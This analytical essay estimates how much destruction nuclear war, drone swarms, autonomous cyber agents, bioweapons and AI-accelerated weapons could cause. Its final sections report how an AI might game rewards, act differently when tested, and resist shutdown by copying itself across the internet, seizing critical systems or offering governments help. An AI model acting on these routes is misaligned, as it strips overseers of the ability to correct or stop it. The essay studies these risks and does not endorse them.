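Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight for months or years. Richard Turco and four colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, brought the idea to wide attention in a 1983 article in *Science*. They simulated wars of several thousand megatons and found that smoke and dust could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower temperatures on land to between −15 and −25 °C. Their model was a single column of air, without winds or an ocean to supply heat, and three-dimensional models soon predicted milder cooling. From 2007, newer models revived the concern in a different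 form by showing soot staying in the air for years.

The flash from a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires as it breaks buildings apart. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a column of hot air rises from the centre and draws in wind from all sides.

The outcome then depends mainly on how high the smoke rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, there is no rain and air mixes very slowly between levels, so soot can stay for years. The dark soot also absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the soot further. Winds spread it around the world.

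Less sunlight then reaches the ground. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall patterns change within about two weeks. Growing seasons shorten and frosts arrive in unexpected months. The soot also damages the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light reaches crops and people once the sky begins to clear.

Each additional unit of soot does less harm than the one before. If a layer of soot only absorbs light, the share of sunlight that gets through is *e*^−*τ*, where *τ* (the optical depth) measures how thick the layer is. At *τ* = 1, about 37% gets through. Doubling the soot cuts this to 14%, and tripling it cuts it to 5%. The first unit of soot therefore blocks 63% of the incoming sunlight, while the third blocks only another 9%. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine committee also expected the loss of sunlight to level off beyond some threshold. This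 somewhat limits the harm that more soot could do, but harvests would already have failed by the time sunlight fell to 5% of its normal level.

The best-known estimates of the famine come from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*. They studied six war scenarios that would put between 5 and 150 teragrams (million tonnes) of soot into the upper atmosphere. They simulated the resulting changes in weather and used them to model major crops and wild-caught fish, and also estimated changes in livestock. They then calculated how many people each country could feed if international trade stopped.

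In the smallest of these wars, India and Pakistan would explode 100 bombs, each about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and about 255 million people would starve by the end of the second year. The team's widely quoted figure of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan is for a much larger exchange, in which 250 bombs of 100 kilotons each would produce 37 teragrams of soot. In the largest scenario, the United States, its allies and Russia would use 4,400 weapons in a week and produce 150 teragrams of soot. CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia* puts the toll at 360 million people killed directly and more than 5 billion, about fourteen times as many, killed by starvation.

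Some of the assumptions behind these figures raise the estimated death toll, such as the assumptions that trade stops completely and that nobody invents new ways to produce food. Xia and colleagues found that cutting food waste would help only a little. But preliminary modelling of the 150-teragram case suggests that people could roughly triple the supply of calories if they also stopped feeding crops to animals, stopped making biofuel and rationed stored food.

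Other assumptions lower the estimated death toll. The calculation assumes that some people get just enough food to live on and the others get none, which keeps as many alive as possible. Real governments would find it very hard to ration food so efficiently. The model also assumes that power grids and transport stay intact. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, and *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* says its effects could range from minor electrical faults to the complete collapse of the grid. Farmers without fuel, fertiliser or working roads would lose much of the harvest assumed in the model.

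### How much soot would rise

The size of the famine depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about this even for the smallest war. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups that reached opposite conclusions. Michael Mills and colleagues concluded in 2014 that 100 bombs would cause a global nuclear winter. They estimated that the fires would produce about 5 teragrams (5 million tonnes) of soot and that the amount in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting value, with more than half remaining after five years.

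*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, examined the same kind of war. It modelled the fireball, the growth of the fire and the rise of the smoke, and used the results in a climate model, rather than starting with a given amount of soot high in the atmosphere. It found much smaller effects and no nuclear winter.

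A rough formula shows how two competent groups can end up so far apart. The mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere is

*M* = *A* × *F* × *b* × *s* × *h*,

where *A* is the area that burns, *F* is the fuel on each square metre, *b* is the share of the fuel that burns, *s* is the share of burnt fuel that turns into soot, and *h* is the share of the soot that rises high enough. Suppose 100 fires each cover 13 square kilometres, about the area that burned at Hiroshima. If they are in city centres with 200 kilograms of fuel per square metre, all the fuel burns, 2% becomes soot and 90% of that rises, the result is 4.7 teragrams. If they are in suburbs with 50 kilograms per square metre, half the fuel burns and only a tenth of the soot rises, the result is less than 0.07 teragrams. These inputs are only illustrative, but a factor of four in the fuel, two in the burning and nine in the rise already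 makes a seventy-fold difference.

Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine estimates, objected that the Los Alamos group had modelled a target more like a suburb than a dense city, used winds that were too strong, and simulated only 40 minutes of burning without a true firestorm. The model also used dry air. In a real plume, water vapour condenses and releases heat, which lifts the smoke higher. But moisture can also work against Robock's case, because clouds that form in the plume may rain out some of the soot. The Los Alamos group published a reply defending its work.

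Smoke from some large fires has stayed low, while smoke from others has reached the stratosphere. In 1991 Sagan and others warned that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells could disturb the climate of much of Asia, but the smoke stayed low and had little effect beyond the region. In 2017, smoke from wildfires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed the soot enough to lift it to about 23 kilometres. So soot can rise as it does in nuclear winter models, if a fire first carries it high enough.

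Another group studied the same regional war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, using one model for individual fire plumes and another for the global climate. According to ZME Science, the study found that fires in dense urban areas could cool the surface by 1 to 1.5 °C, about three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, while suburban fires would cause little or no cooling. This suggests that the two sides disagree more about what would burn than about how the atmosphere would respond.

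The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine committee did not settle the matter. It ran no models of its own, did not link particular wars to particular outcomes and had no mandate to study fallout. Ross (2025) writes in the title of *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists "are divided". The committee found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how food systems and societies would respond. Researchers understand relatively well how soot in the stratosphere cools the surface. The committee recommended that different groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists do for global warming.

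Neither side's results for 100 small bombs can simply be scaled up to a war between the United States and Russia. Such a war would involve far larger weapons and many more cities, refineries and fuel depots, but warheads might also fall on missile silos in open country, where there is little to burn. The largest famine scenario also assumes 4,400 weapons, more than twice the 2,000 in the committee's largest war. Even so, if only a tenth of the 150 teragrams of soot reached the stratosphere, that would be three times the amount in the scenario where 255 million people starve. The most pessimistic soot estimates would therefore have to be right for a famine to kill most of humanity, but not for it to be the largest in history.

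### Could everyone die?

In 2025, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that helped develop American nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Vermeer explains their reasoning in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

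They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI gained control of all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Humans are too numerous and too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all. An AI that burned the most fuel-dense places on the planet would still produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. They were less confident that people would survive the other two threats, and thought that a combination of engineered pathogens, or the secret production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, might kill everyone.

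In a war between states, generals want to win, so they hold some weapons in reserve and aim many others at military sites. The AI in RAND's scenario fires every weapon where it would kill the most people. If humanity would probably survive that, it would probably also survive a war between governments with the same arsenals.

A disaster much smaller than the asteroid impact, which wiped out every large land animal, could still kill people on an enormous scale. Humanity's numbers, stored food, and ability to move and to eat almost anything protect it from extinction. Killing 99% of 8.2 billion people would leave 82 million. Vermeer estimates that a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species, so a catastrophe could kill all but one person in two million and still fall short of extinction. As the death toll rises, the survivors are increasingly people who live in remote places,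 have food or are well hidden.

Critics of the RAND report answer that it sets the wrong test, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that frightened or deceived people into submission could kill the survivors later, by any means and over any length of time. The critics also doubt that human researchers can list all the methods available to something much more intelligent than humans.

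These are good objections to the claim that AI could not cause extinction, but RAND does not go that far. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with the four capabilities his team considered necessary: a goal of extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help and avoid detection, and the ability to keep operating without people. The objections are much weaker against the finding about nuclear war, because they concern what a hostile AI might do after the explosions, and in an ordinary war between states no such AI would be hunting the survivors.

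A more serious gap is that a harm can be terminal without causing extinction, if it cripples humanity beyond recovery. *Extinction of the human species* likewise judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. A comment on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* accepts that nuclear war is not a direct extinction risk but argues that counting casualties misses much of the damage. A war that wrecked the present nuclear powers could end international cooperation, replace liberal democracies with something worse, or lead to the use of biological weapons when defences against them had failed.

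### Countries outside the war

A war among only some countries could cause a global catastrophe because, as Xia and colleagues stress, soot that reaches the upper atmosphere spreads around the world. The United States, its NATO allies and Russia together have about 1.1 billion people, so if a war among them starved more than 5 billion, most of the dead would be citizens of countries that had taken no part.

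The severity of the cooling would vary by region. Most of the likely targets are in the northern hemisphere, and continental interiors would cool more than coasts and islands. Countries that import much of their food would suffer first, because exporters would stop selling before the worst harvests. In the model used by Xia and colleagues, Australia and New Zealand could still feed their people after the largest war, mainly because they would still harvest wheat. The team also expected both countries to face large numbers of refugees.

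*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks more closely at New Zealand. It tests which crops could feed the country under several levels of soot, including none, if all trade stopped, even with Australia. The researchers left out food already waiting for export because it is mostly dairy products and frozen meat and would soon run out. New Zealand normally produces far more food than it eats, but much of that food depends on grass, so its farmers might have to switch quickly to hardier crops.

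Such a refuge would need more than food. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports its refined fuel and most of its medicines and machinery. Its government would have to keep order while rationing diesel and deciding how to handle refugees arriving by ship. Crop models cannot predict how well it would cope. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine lists panic, hoarding and restrictions on civil liberties among the possible effects of a nuclear war, and regards human behaviour as one of the hardest things to forecast.

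Whether the harm counts as global depends mostly on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. With 150 teragrams, nearly every country would face famine and the few exceptions would be isolated. With very little, the countries under attack could be ruined while the rest went through a severe economic crisis, which would be endurable in Bostrom's sense. The models don't show all of humanity dying in either case, so a nuclear war would probably have global effects but be terminal for only some of the people it affected.

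### What past wars suggest

The death tolls of past wars offer another way to look for an upper limit on a war's deaths. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, or some 3% of the world's population. A war that killed everyone would have to kill about thirty times that share. The sizes of wars vary far more widely than people's heights, most of which are close to the average, so this gap alone doesn't make such a war almost unimaginable.

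Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). The larger wars fit a heavy-tailed distribution called a power law, in which extreme events are rare but much less rare than intuition suggests. If *m* is the smallest death toll to which the law applies, the chance that a war of at least that size kills *x* or more is

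*P*(*X* ≥ *x*) = (*x* / *m*)^−(*α* − 1).

Clauset estimated *α* at about 1.53 and *m* at about 7,000 battle deaths. With these values, raising the death threshold tenfold makes wars that reach it only about 3.4 times as rare, since 10^0.53 ≈ 3.4. About one in 540 wars above the minimum would cause at least a billion battle deaths. States have fought a war above the minimum about once every four years, so the formula implies a billion-death war roughly once every two thousand years.

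The formula has no upper limit, so it gives some chance of a war that kills more people than exist. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), which covers about two thousand years of conflict, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb capped the death toll at the world's population and adjusted the data so that standard methods for extreme events would work. Their estimate of the average toll of large conflicts was considerably higher than the average in the historical record. The historical average understates the danger because the worst possible wars are so rare that the record contains few or none of them.

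It is disputed whether the curve can support conclusions about wars far larger than any in the data. Only a handful of wars, above all the two world wars, provide data on its far end. A curve that stopped at 500 million deaths would fit past wars about as well as one that continued to 8 billion. Past wars also grew because more states joined and kept fighting for years, and they ended when one side could not continue. That process would not lead armies to hunt down people in uninvolved countries after the fighting had stopped.

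Nuclear weapons change the process that Clauset's data describe. They may make great wars rarer, since leaders are afraid to start them, but a war that did occur could kill more people in a day than earlier ones did in years. The data also count only battle deaths, which leaves out famine, the main cause of death in the nuclear winter estimates. The statistics are a good reason not to assume that the Second World War was the worst war possible, but they can't show that a war could kill everyone, because that depends on weapons and food supplies that the historical record does not include.

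### What AI changes

Most of AI's influence on a nuclear war would come before the warheads exploded. Maas and colleagues think AI could raise nuclear risk in six ways, all of which concern the likelihood of escalation. SIPRI describes growing uncertainty about how far states are integrating AI into the systems that command their nuclear forces, so it is hard to say how much AI already affects that likelihood.

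AI could also affect how much soot a war produces by changing which targets are struck. If it helped an attacker find mobile launchers in forests and open country, the attacker might aim more warheads at places with less to burn than a city. A defender that expected to lose most of its weapons might aim the remaining ones at cities, where a few warheads do the most damage and start the largest fires. Better guidance might let conventional missiles destroy some targets that now require nuclear ones, which would reduce the soot.

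Arsenals could also grow over a longer period. A government might build more warheads if it feared that an AI-assisted first strike would destroy many of its existing ones, or that better missile defences would intercept them. This would increase the maximum destruction a nuclear war could cause, and it could happen even if the fears were unfounded.

AI does not change how much destruction a given nuclear exchange causes. If the same warheads explode over the same cities in the same weather, they release the same heat and the fires produce the same soot, whether a president ordered the launch after careful thought or in response to a computer's false alarm.

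## Whether weapons built with AI could destroy more

An AI competition could also produce weapons that do more damage than nuclear ones. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) compare the possible consequences of military AI with those of gunpowder and nuclear arms, and warn that wars fought with AI could escalate until they threatened humanity's existence. RAND's researchers did not expect today's nuclear arsenals to kill everyone, so a new weapon would have to be more destructive than those arsenals to threaten extinction.

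The most harm a weapon could do depends heavily on whether it can copy itself. Factories have to build every warhead and drone, so factory output limits the harm they can do. Software and germs can copy themselves, so a small initial stock of either could in principle spread worldwide.

### Swarms of autonomous weapons

Armies already use weapons that can pick out targets on their own. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI to find it. Russia has used it widely in Ukraine.

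People who fear swarms of autonomous weapons point out that mass killing has always needed many willing people. If drones could find and attack people without operators, one commander could kill as many people as he had drones for. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) says there is a strong case for classing armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, citing the analyst Zachary Kallenborn.

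If each drone costs *c*, including delivery, and a share *p* of the drones kill one person each, then killing *N* people costs

*N* × *c* / *p*.

Maas and colleagues cite the physicist Anthony Aguirre's estimate that an anti-personnel drone could cost as little as $100. If delivery doubles the cost and half the drones succeed, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. One North Korean nuclear warhead costs an estimated $18 million to $53 million. At Aguirre's rate, killing all 8.2 billion people would cost about $3.3 trillion, more than the world's military spending in 2024.

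Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, assumes a lower price per drone and still finds it impractical to kill everyone with them. One $30 drone per person, with the population rounded up to 10 billion, would cost $300 billion before delivery, and he doubts that a superpower would spend more than $100 billion on such a weapon. At 100 grams each, the drones would weigh a million tonnes. Because a small battery lasts about ten minutes, they would also have to be carried to within a kilometre or two of nearly everyone on Earth. Turchin thinks swarms could become a global catastrophic risk only if AGI came late, drones cost less than a dollar, defences lagged behind and armies planned to use swarms against civilians.

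Maas and colleagues doubt that drone swarms alone could cause a global catastrophe in the near future, even though they set the threshold far below extinction, at a million or more people killed across several regions within a few years. They argue that states already have weapons at least as destructive, that swarms would probably cost somewhat more per death than most of these, and that industry could not supply enough drones. In 2019 the defence information company Janes expected the world to buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Loading each drone with more explosive would not help much, because explosives would then be scarce.

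Drone production in the war in Ukraine has made the supply argument out of date. Ukraine planned to make more than 7 million drones in 2026, according to online.ua's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Independent analysts expected 5 or 6 million, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* (2026), and some Ukrainian officials have spoken of more than 30 million a year. Ukraine's commander-in-chief says Russia can make over 19,000 small piloted drones a day (Dagens' *February status* (2026)), or about 7 million a year.

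The same war suggests that Aguirre's price per death is far too low for a defended target. Ukraine signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, and it claims that its drones killed or seriously wounded 193,500 Russian soldiers between January and mid-July (Hodunova, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*, 2026). That is about $39,000 per casualty, nearly a hundred times Aguirre's figure per death, even though many of the casualties survived. The comparison is rough because the contracts cover every type of drone, including those used for reconnaissance and against vehicles. By late October the claimed total had reached 302,000 (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). At the planned rate of production, Ukraine would have built about 19 drones for each of those casualties.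 Outsiders cannot verify Ukraine's figures for Russian losses.

Unprotected civilians would be easier to kill than soldiers with jammers and trenches, so the number of drones per death in a massacre probably lies between Aguirre's figure of two and Ukraine's figure of nineteen. Killing a million people would then take between 2 million and 19 million drones, which Ukraine alone could build in less than three years at its planned rate. Killing everyone at two drones per death would take 16.4 billion, or more than five centuries of production at 30 million a year. Factories could therefore build enough drones for a catastrophe by the standard of Maas and colleagues, if a state were willing to aim at civilians and could deliver the swarms, but nowhere near enough to cause extinction.

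There are also political reasons for doubt, because a nuclear-armed state gains little from drone swarms, which Kallenborn compares to the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki rather than to the largest hydrogen bombs. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* therefore predicts that swarms will appeal more to rogue states than to great powers. Maas and colleagues leave open the use of swarms for genocide or repression, since a drone that can recognise people can also choose which of them to target. Such a genocide could be terminal for the people targeted without being a global catastrophe.

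Swarms could do more harm as one part of a larger war. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* treats autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" that raises the risk of great-power and nuclear war. Turchin imagines a world war in which nuclear weapons destroy cities and bunkers, disease reaches remote populations, and drones attack scattered or lightly protected people, so those who survive one weapon might die from another. But the combatants would have little reason to pursue people in remote places who had no part in the fighting, and Turchin thinks swarms would more likely contribute to the collapse of civilisation than to extinction.

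### Cyber agents that attack infrastructure

A drone that its operators can no longer control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, but software has no such limit. Dubber and Lazar (2025) start from this difference in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They use "MAICA" to mean an AI agent that plans and carries out cyberattacks without human direction. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one, but they thought the main remaining task was to combine existing tools into a reliable system, which would not require superintelligence.

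They expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening civilian lives is an effective way to coerce an enemy. States already prepare for such attacks. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023.

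A cyber agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", a digital version of the Soviet Perimeter system. It would retaliate automatically if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar think this would especially attract smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They also expect competition to push states to field agents before testing them properly.

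An agent that spread out of control could be extremely hard to remove. It could place copies in many countries, or divide itself among machines so that it kept working when defenders shut some of them down. Defenders would have to find every fragment, and Dubber and Lazar think that removing the agent completely might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. They concede that slow and unreliable connections would limit a scattered agent, but they think a well-funded state could solve this engineering problem within a few years.

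Current AI systems can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions, and an enemy could feed an agent false information. Dubber and Lazar answer that computers communicate by fixed rules, which makes networks easier for software to handle than a battlefield. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 caused more than $14 billion in damage, although neither could adapt. Dubber and Lazar also doubt that defenders would notice all the network traffic, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without being detected promptly. They expect a ban to fail because a state that reveals its cyberweapons for inspection shows its rivals how to block them.

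These replies make a serious attack plausible, but they do not establish how many people it would kill. Dubber and Lazar give no estimate, and their definition of catastrophe is broad, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at its lower end. The tsunami killed roughly 230,000 people, but the loss was neither global nor terminal for humanity.

The harm could well be global. NotPetya began as an attack on Ukraine and spread to companies around the world, and a self-copying agent could just as easily harm neutral countries or the state that launched it. Whether the harm could be terminal depends mostly on how long essential services stayed down. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment at the substations by hand. A more capable agent could attack again after each repair, or damage large transformers, which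 take a year or more to replace. A long blackout across several continents would stop water pumps, hospitals and food distribution, and could plausibly kill millions.

However, such an agent needs the electricity and networks it attacks. The longer and wider the blackout, the fewer machines it has to run on, although copies could survive in storage or in data centres with their own generators. People could also disconnect power stations and waterworks and run them by hand, at great expense. Dubber and Lazar recommend preparing for this with manual controls, separated networks and paper records, but say many operators lack them because of the cost. A cyber agent alone therefore seems much more likely to cause a long global emergency than a terminal catastrophe. It would be more dangerous after a nuclear war, when survivors would already be short of food, spare parts and engineers.

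### State biological weapons

Engineered pathogens are the strongest candidate for a weapon that could kill more people than today's nuclear arsenals could. A contagious disease multiplies in its victims and crosses borders with travellers, so neither the size of the stockpile nor the choice of target limits the number of deaths. RAND's researchers were more worried about pathogens than about nuclear war.

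Biological weapons appeal to states first because they are cheap. Maas and colleagues cite a 1969 United Nations study which estimated that causing civilian casualties would cost about $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological weapons, though they warn that these figures are badly out of date. A government without nuclear weapons might see biological weapons as a cheap deterrent. A state might also want them because it suspected its rival had them, or because it hoped to pass off an attack as a natural outbreak.

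Disease is a poor weapon for most military purposes because it acts slowly, its effects are hard to predict, and it can spread to the attacker's own troops and citizens. Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already provided a deterrent. His advisers also saw that cheap weapons of mass destruction would help weaker states more than the United States.

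The Soviet Union instead secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, in 1972. It did this through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it had prepared contagious diseases, including smallpox, for use against distant enemy cities in an all-out war. Historians have not been able to confirm all of his claims.

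Suspicion helped sustain the Soviet programme. The convention had no inspection system, and many Soviet officials believed that the Americans had secretly continued their own programme. Alibek wrote that he believed this until he visited former American weapons sites in 1991. The race continued for about two decades after the United States had dropped out.

By speeding up biological research, AI could allow a biological weapons programme that once needed thousands of specialists to run with far fewer, which would make it cheaper and easier to hide. Better medicine might also persuade a government that it could protect its own people from a disease it released. The same research would help other countries detect outbreaks and develop vaccines, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

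It is also uncertain how many people an engineered pathogen could kill. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, around 3% of humanity, and no known disease has come close to killing everyone. Distance and quarantine would probably protect some communities. But this evidence comes mostly from natural diseases, so it doesn't set a firm limit on how deadly a disease designed to do harm could be. A pathogen could meet the global criterion more easily than any other existing kind of weapon. Nobody has shown that one could also be terminal, and the case that it could rests on the lack of any proven limit.

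### Weapons that nobody has invented

Every estimate of the most destruction weapons could cause is based on known weapons. A survey of the world's arsenals in 1925 would have included poison gas and bomber aircraft but missed the atomic bomb, which came twenty years later. If AI makes research much faster, a similarly unforeseen weapon could be built before anyone had revised the estimates.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI's total research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year. At these rates, if AI systems did as much research as all human scientists combined, total research effort would be about thirteen times as large a year later. Discoveries would increase by less than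 that, since easy ideas run out and experiments take time, but progress would still be much faster than before.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger of rapid technological change by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. Governments would have weeks to absorb changes that in reality took years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new destructive technologies to include some that nobody has yet thought of. Drexler also thinks a war between AI-equipped powers might involve "presently unknown weapons and tactics", and that one side could become strong enough to dominate the other.

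Nuclear weapons were the only invention of the past century that clearly increased how much destruction a weapon could cause. If such inventions arrive at random about once a century, and AI fits a century of research into ten years, the chance of at least one more in that decade is 1 − *e*^−1, or about 63%. But this rough estimate rests on a single example, which is very weak evidence for a rate. The superpowers also spent heavily on military research after they developed the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s and found nothing with greater explosive power. The laws of physics may allow few weapons that are both more destructive and practical to build. Faster research would lead to such weapons sooner only if they are possible.

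Production and testing would also slow the arrival of new weapons. More than 90% of the Manhattan Project's money went on building factories and producing nuclear material, and faster thinking would not have done that work. Drexler thinks the mass deployment of new systems will have to wait for productive capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in fields that depend on expensive or lengthy experiments than in those where computers can simulate the results. But they also expect AI to bring an explosive expansion of industry, which would reduce these delays over time. The delays offer the least protection against weapons that copy themselves, because those need no large factory once they work.

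Defences would improve too. AI could find and repair weaknesses in software, and faster biology could produce better vaccines. Drexler considers it most likely that highly secure software will come first, which would help against cyber agents, and that defensive weapons will be deployed on a large scale last, because this depends on all the earlier steps. Even if defence eventually wins, there could be a dangerous period when new weapons exist but defences against them do not. *AI and Cheap Weapons* adds that the price of AI able to design weapons will keep falling, so more governments and private groups would have access to it during that period.

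### Would anyone build a weapon that could kill its owner?

A government fights to gain or protect something, so a weapon that would also destroy its own country seems to have little military value. *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* makes this point by contrasting biological weapons, which threaten the people who use them, with drone swarms that an attacker could confine to one city. If this reasoning is right, military competition should favour weapons that their owners can control, and the most destruction such weapons can cause tends to be lower.

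In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined a "Doomsday Machine", a device buried deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off automatically if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. No enemy could disarm it or doubt that it would retaliate.

Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He thought a doomsday machine might satisfy the first five better than real weapons did, but it failed the last completely, because nobody could limit the result if deterrence failed even once. Kahn considered this unacceptable and doubted that either superpower would build such a machine. As far as anyone knows, neither did. Perimeter came closest, but it would have launched an ordinary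 nuclear arsenal.

This history supports the view that governments avoid weapons that could only kill everyone. It also shows a weakness in that view, because states keep deterrents they hope never to use. A weapon that is useless on a battlefield could still be valuable as a threat, particularly to a weak state that expects to lose any ordinary war. Such a state might even prefer a weapon it could not call back, because its enemies would be more likely to believe the threat.

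The Soviet biological programme is stronger evidence against the reply than Kahn's thought experiment, because it existed. Soviet planners knew that a contagious disease could spread back to their own country, and if Alibek is right, they prepared such diseases anyway. They may have expected distance and vaccines to protect them, or assumed that an all-out nuclear war would leave little to protect. If they assumed the latter, they had much less reason to care that the weapons were hard to control.

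A government can also build far more of a weapon than it could sensibly use. The superpowers did this with nuclear weapons so that enough would survive a first strike to retaliate. Turchin estimates that the Soviet arsenal was about a hundred times the size needed against an undefended United States. He thinks the same reasoning could lead governments to build very large drone armies, which might later attack people nobody meant to target.

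A weapon that no one considers useful can still be released by accident. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air, killing at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the outbreak stayed local. A contagious weapon released in a similar accident could spread far beyond the country that made it.

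## How racing could lead to loss of control over AI

An AI system that humans could no longer correct might go on doing harm after a war had ended, whether because one side won, gave up or ran out of weapons. Its actions would depend on its own aims, meaning the outcomes it consistently acts to bring about, so neither a government's interests nor the size of an arsenal would limit the damage.

A state at war usually has reasons to limit its attacks, but an uncontrolled AI might have none. It could use any weapons it could reach, or persuade people to use theirs, and it would not have to finish quickly. There is therefore no known limit to the destruction that loss of control could cause, though the AI would still need electricity, computers and some means of acting in the physical world.

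RAND's researchers thought an AI would need to aim for human extinction to cause it, but that may be too strict a requirement. Rendall and colleagues think the main danger is an AI that harms people as a side effect of pursuing its aims, for instance by using up resources they need. They quote Stephen Hawking, who compared such an AI to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without malice towards ants.

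### Why an AI might resist correction

Developers mostly train AI systems instead of writing goals into them. One central method, reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. A system that behaves well throughout training may do so for the wrong reason, because many aims can produce the same behaviour. It might then act very differently once people start using it. Testing does not fully solve the problem, since frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

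Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more power and resources, and a system that is switched off can achieve almost nothing. A capable AI could therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its aims. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it on. They also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its source code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Military rivalry would help such an AI, because a government that refused the offer would have to worry that a rival had accepted it.

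Nobody knows how likely this is. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though an AI could seek power without gaining much. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems posed a large existential risk or that they posed none.

### What is new about this arms race

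States in earlier arms races mainly feared falling behind a rival and provoking a war. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race adds a third danger, which is that all the competitors could lose control of the AI they are racing to build.

The danger of losing control of a weapon is not entirely new. A Soviet laboratory accidentally released anthrax at Sverdlovsk, and both superpowers worried about unauthorised nuclear launches. The new part of the danger is that an AI system, unlike anthrax spores, might detect attempts to correct it and work against them.

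A state usually benefits when a rival's weapons fail, but no state would benefit if a rival lost control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think governments have a similar incentive to share methods for controlling AI with rivals.

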